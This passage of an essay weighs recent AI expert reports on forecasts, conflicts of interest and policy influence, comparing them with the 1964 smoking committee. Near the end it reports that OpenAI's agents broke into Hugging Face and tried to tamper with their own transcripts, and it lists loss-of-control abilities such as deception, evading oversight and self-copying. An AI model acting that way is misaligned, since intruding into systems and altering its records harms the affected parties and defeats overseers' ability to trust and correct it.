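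Bengio and colleagues also had to work without the training data, internal test results and unreleased models that developers keep private. They could explain what outsiders don't know and mark company sources with an asterisk, but they couldn't check those sources against internal records. The 1964 committee had a similar problem with nicotine, but it could still reach a firm conclusion on lung cancer because independent scientists could count deaths without a cigarette maker's help.

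#### How quickly the findings age

The February edition used evidence published before December 2025. At that point, AI agents had an 80 percent success rate on software tasks that took a person about half an hour. Bengio and colleagues calculated that if the length of these tasks kept doubling every seven months, agents would handle projects lasting days by the end of the decade. By July, a United Nations panel put the doubling time at four to seven months and said that agents would soon complete tasks lasting days or weeks if the trend continued. The two panels may have used different success rates, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But an official who relied on the February edition for its full year would have been planning with an outdated estimate by summer.

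The writing team can publish shorter updates between editions, as it did in October 2025, according to the Wikipedia article *International AI Safety Report*. An update is a quick way to correct a number, but it is less useful after an event like the July attack on Hugging Face, which took outside investigators weeks to examine.

#### Has any law relied on it?

It is hard to trace any law to the report. California passed SB 53 and the EU published its code of practice in 2025, before this edition came out. New York amended its RAISE Act a month after its release, but closely followed California's text. The first edition, from January 2025, may have influenced some of these rules indirectly.

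Another expert report has a clearer connection to a law. After vetoing SB 1047 in 2024, Governor Newsom asked a group of academics for advice on regulating frontier models. They recommended incident reporting, whistleblower protections and more transparency, and the legislature cited their work in SB 53. The group advised a state government that was ready to legislate, whereas Bengio and colleagues deliberately made no policy recommendations. The 1964 committee didn't propose specific remedies either, but it said smoking was dangerous enough to warrant action.

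### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI in August 2025. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel* (2026) reports that the Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. In July, days before governments met in Geneva to discuss AI, the panel published its first assessment, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). It plans to update the report during the year and publish briefs on particular topics.

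The members agreed to the report by "broad consensus", so none of them has to endorse every point. The report covers far more than frontier safety, including education, farming and languages that AI models handle badly. On safety tests, the members wrote that governments' experts mostly see "the testing data that developers choose to share". An outside watchdog could cite that sentence, from a panel with members from the United States, China and Russia, to support a demand for independent testing. But the American government can easily dismiss a panel it voted against.

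### The September paper

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) addresses a narrower question. It defines an intelligence explosion as the compression of years of AI progress into months or less because AI systems have taken over the work of improving AI.

The argument depends on a number, *r*, which compares the gains from extra research with the growing difficulty of finding new improvements. After full automation, more efficient software would let the same chips run more AI researchers, who would improve the software further. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1. If it is below 1, the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than the workforce, and progress slows. In a simple version of the model, an *r* of 1.5 makes each doubling of efficiency take about a fifth less time than the one before.

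Historical data from three areas of AI research gave central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half. Chan and colleagues stress that these estimates rest on limited data. A shortage of chips for experiments, tasks that AI can't do, or training runs that take months could prevent the acceleration. They found mixed evidence on chips and no direct evidence on how much slow training runs would matter.

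The paper is an argument by people who broadly agree, not the work of an appointed panel. Its authors don't include Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and doubts that language models can lead to human-level intelligence. Bengio is an author and also co-chairs the UN panel, and at least three other authors had helped write the International AI Safety Report. The three documents therefore provide less independent confirmation of each other than their long lists of names suggest.

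#### Company scientists as authors

The authors include OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Microsoft chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz. They signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), so the paper doesn't commit their employers.

People who run AI research can judge whether a proposed mechanism resembles what happens in their labs. But the paper's main figures on automation come from reports the companies had already published, such as Anthropic's estimate that AI completed 26 percent of its research work with only high-level supervision. Chan and colleagues say that much of the data needed to settle the question exists only inside the companies. Pachocki and Clark presumably know some of it but aren't free to publish it.

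Their employers could also benefit if people believe that AI is about to become enormously powerful. But the paper proposes that governments consider compulsory reporting and independent evaluators, which would burden those employers. The conflict of interest would be much worse if company scientists sat on a panel that had to judge whether their own company's model was safe.

Terry's committee offers a reasonable compromise. The tobacco industry could object to members and submit evidence, but it didn't write the conclusions. The International AI Safety Report similarly lets AI companies comment as reviewers, but the writers may reject their comments. Neither arrangement forces a company to reveal damaging research.

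### How far apart the forecasts are

In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects). The AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, publishes much earlier dates, but for different milestones.

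| Forecaster | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Superforecasters in the same survey | The same | 2047, on the same condition |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | A developer would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software | Mid-2028 |

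Kokotajlo's date comes from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). His milestone concerns one occupation, so a company could reach it long before AI outperformed most lawyers and accountants. The different definitions explain only part of the gap. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites the group's November update, whose title says that an intelligence explosion looks likely in 2027 "after all". Anyone who believes that would also consider 2050 far too late for the survey's milestone.

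Forecasts of rapid AI progress have changed a lot. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) estimated that fully automated coding would arrive three to five years later than the group's previous model had estimated. Within a few months, Kokotajlo had shifted his own median estimate earlier by more than a year. Forecasters who expected slower progress have also been wrong. The UN panel notes that AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad significantly earlier than many experts had predicted.

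More precise questions can make the disagreement easier to examine. Bengio and colleagues describe a pilot study that asked whether AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had made between 2018 and 2024. AI forecasting experts gave this a median probability of 20 percent, and superforecasters gave it 8 percent. Estimates rose to 18 percent when forecasters assumed that AI could outperform human researchers on month-long projects. The increase suggests part of the dispute is about whether AI will reach that level, which a test could help settle.

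### Can a report that records disagreement change policy?

Climate policy suggests that governments can take limited action on a consensus report before the science is certain. In 1990 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change wrote that scientists were unlikely to detect an enhanced greenhouse effect unequivocally for a decade or more. Governments still adopted a climate treaty in 1992, which required them to report their emissions but set no binding limits on those emissions.

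A report on AI could similarly support measures that make sense under several forecasts. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how much of their research is done by AI and how fast their models are improving. These figures would help detect an intelligence explosion, and would be evidence against the theory that automating research causes one if automation kept rising and progress didn't accelerate. A ban on training larger models is harder to base on a report whose authors think AI progress could plausibly either stall or accelerate.

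Opponents of regulation can cite the same uncertainty. A company can point to the experts who find loss of control implausible, just as cigarette makers could cite the 1964 committee's view that smoking wasn't an addiction. Outside watchdogs therefore benefit when a panel explains what evidence would change its members' minds. A company that calls the science unsettled then has to explain why it won't provide that evidence.

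A report can give people shared terms even when experts disagree. Before the International AI Safety Report, one person might have used "loss of control" to mean a chatbot ignoring instructions, and another to mean the end of human civilisation. The report reserves the term for cases in which regaining control would be impossible or extremely costly, and lists the abilities an AI system would probably need for that to happen, including deception, evading oversight and copying itself to other computers.

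The list also provides a baseline. In February, they wrote that AI systems had shown these abilities only in rudimentary form, mostly in laboratory tests, and usually failed or got caught. Five months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. Critics and sceptics can use the list to argue about which of these abilities the agents showed.
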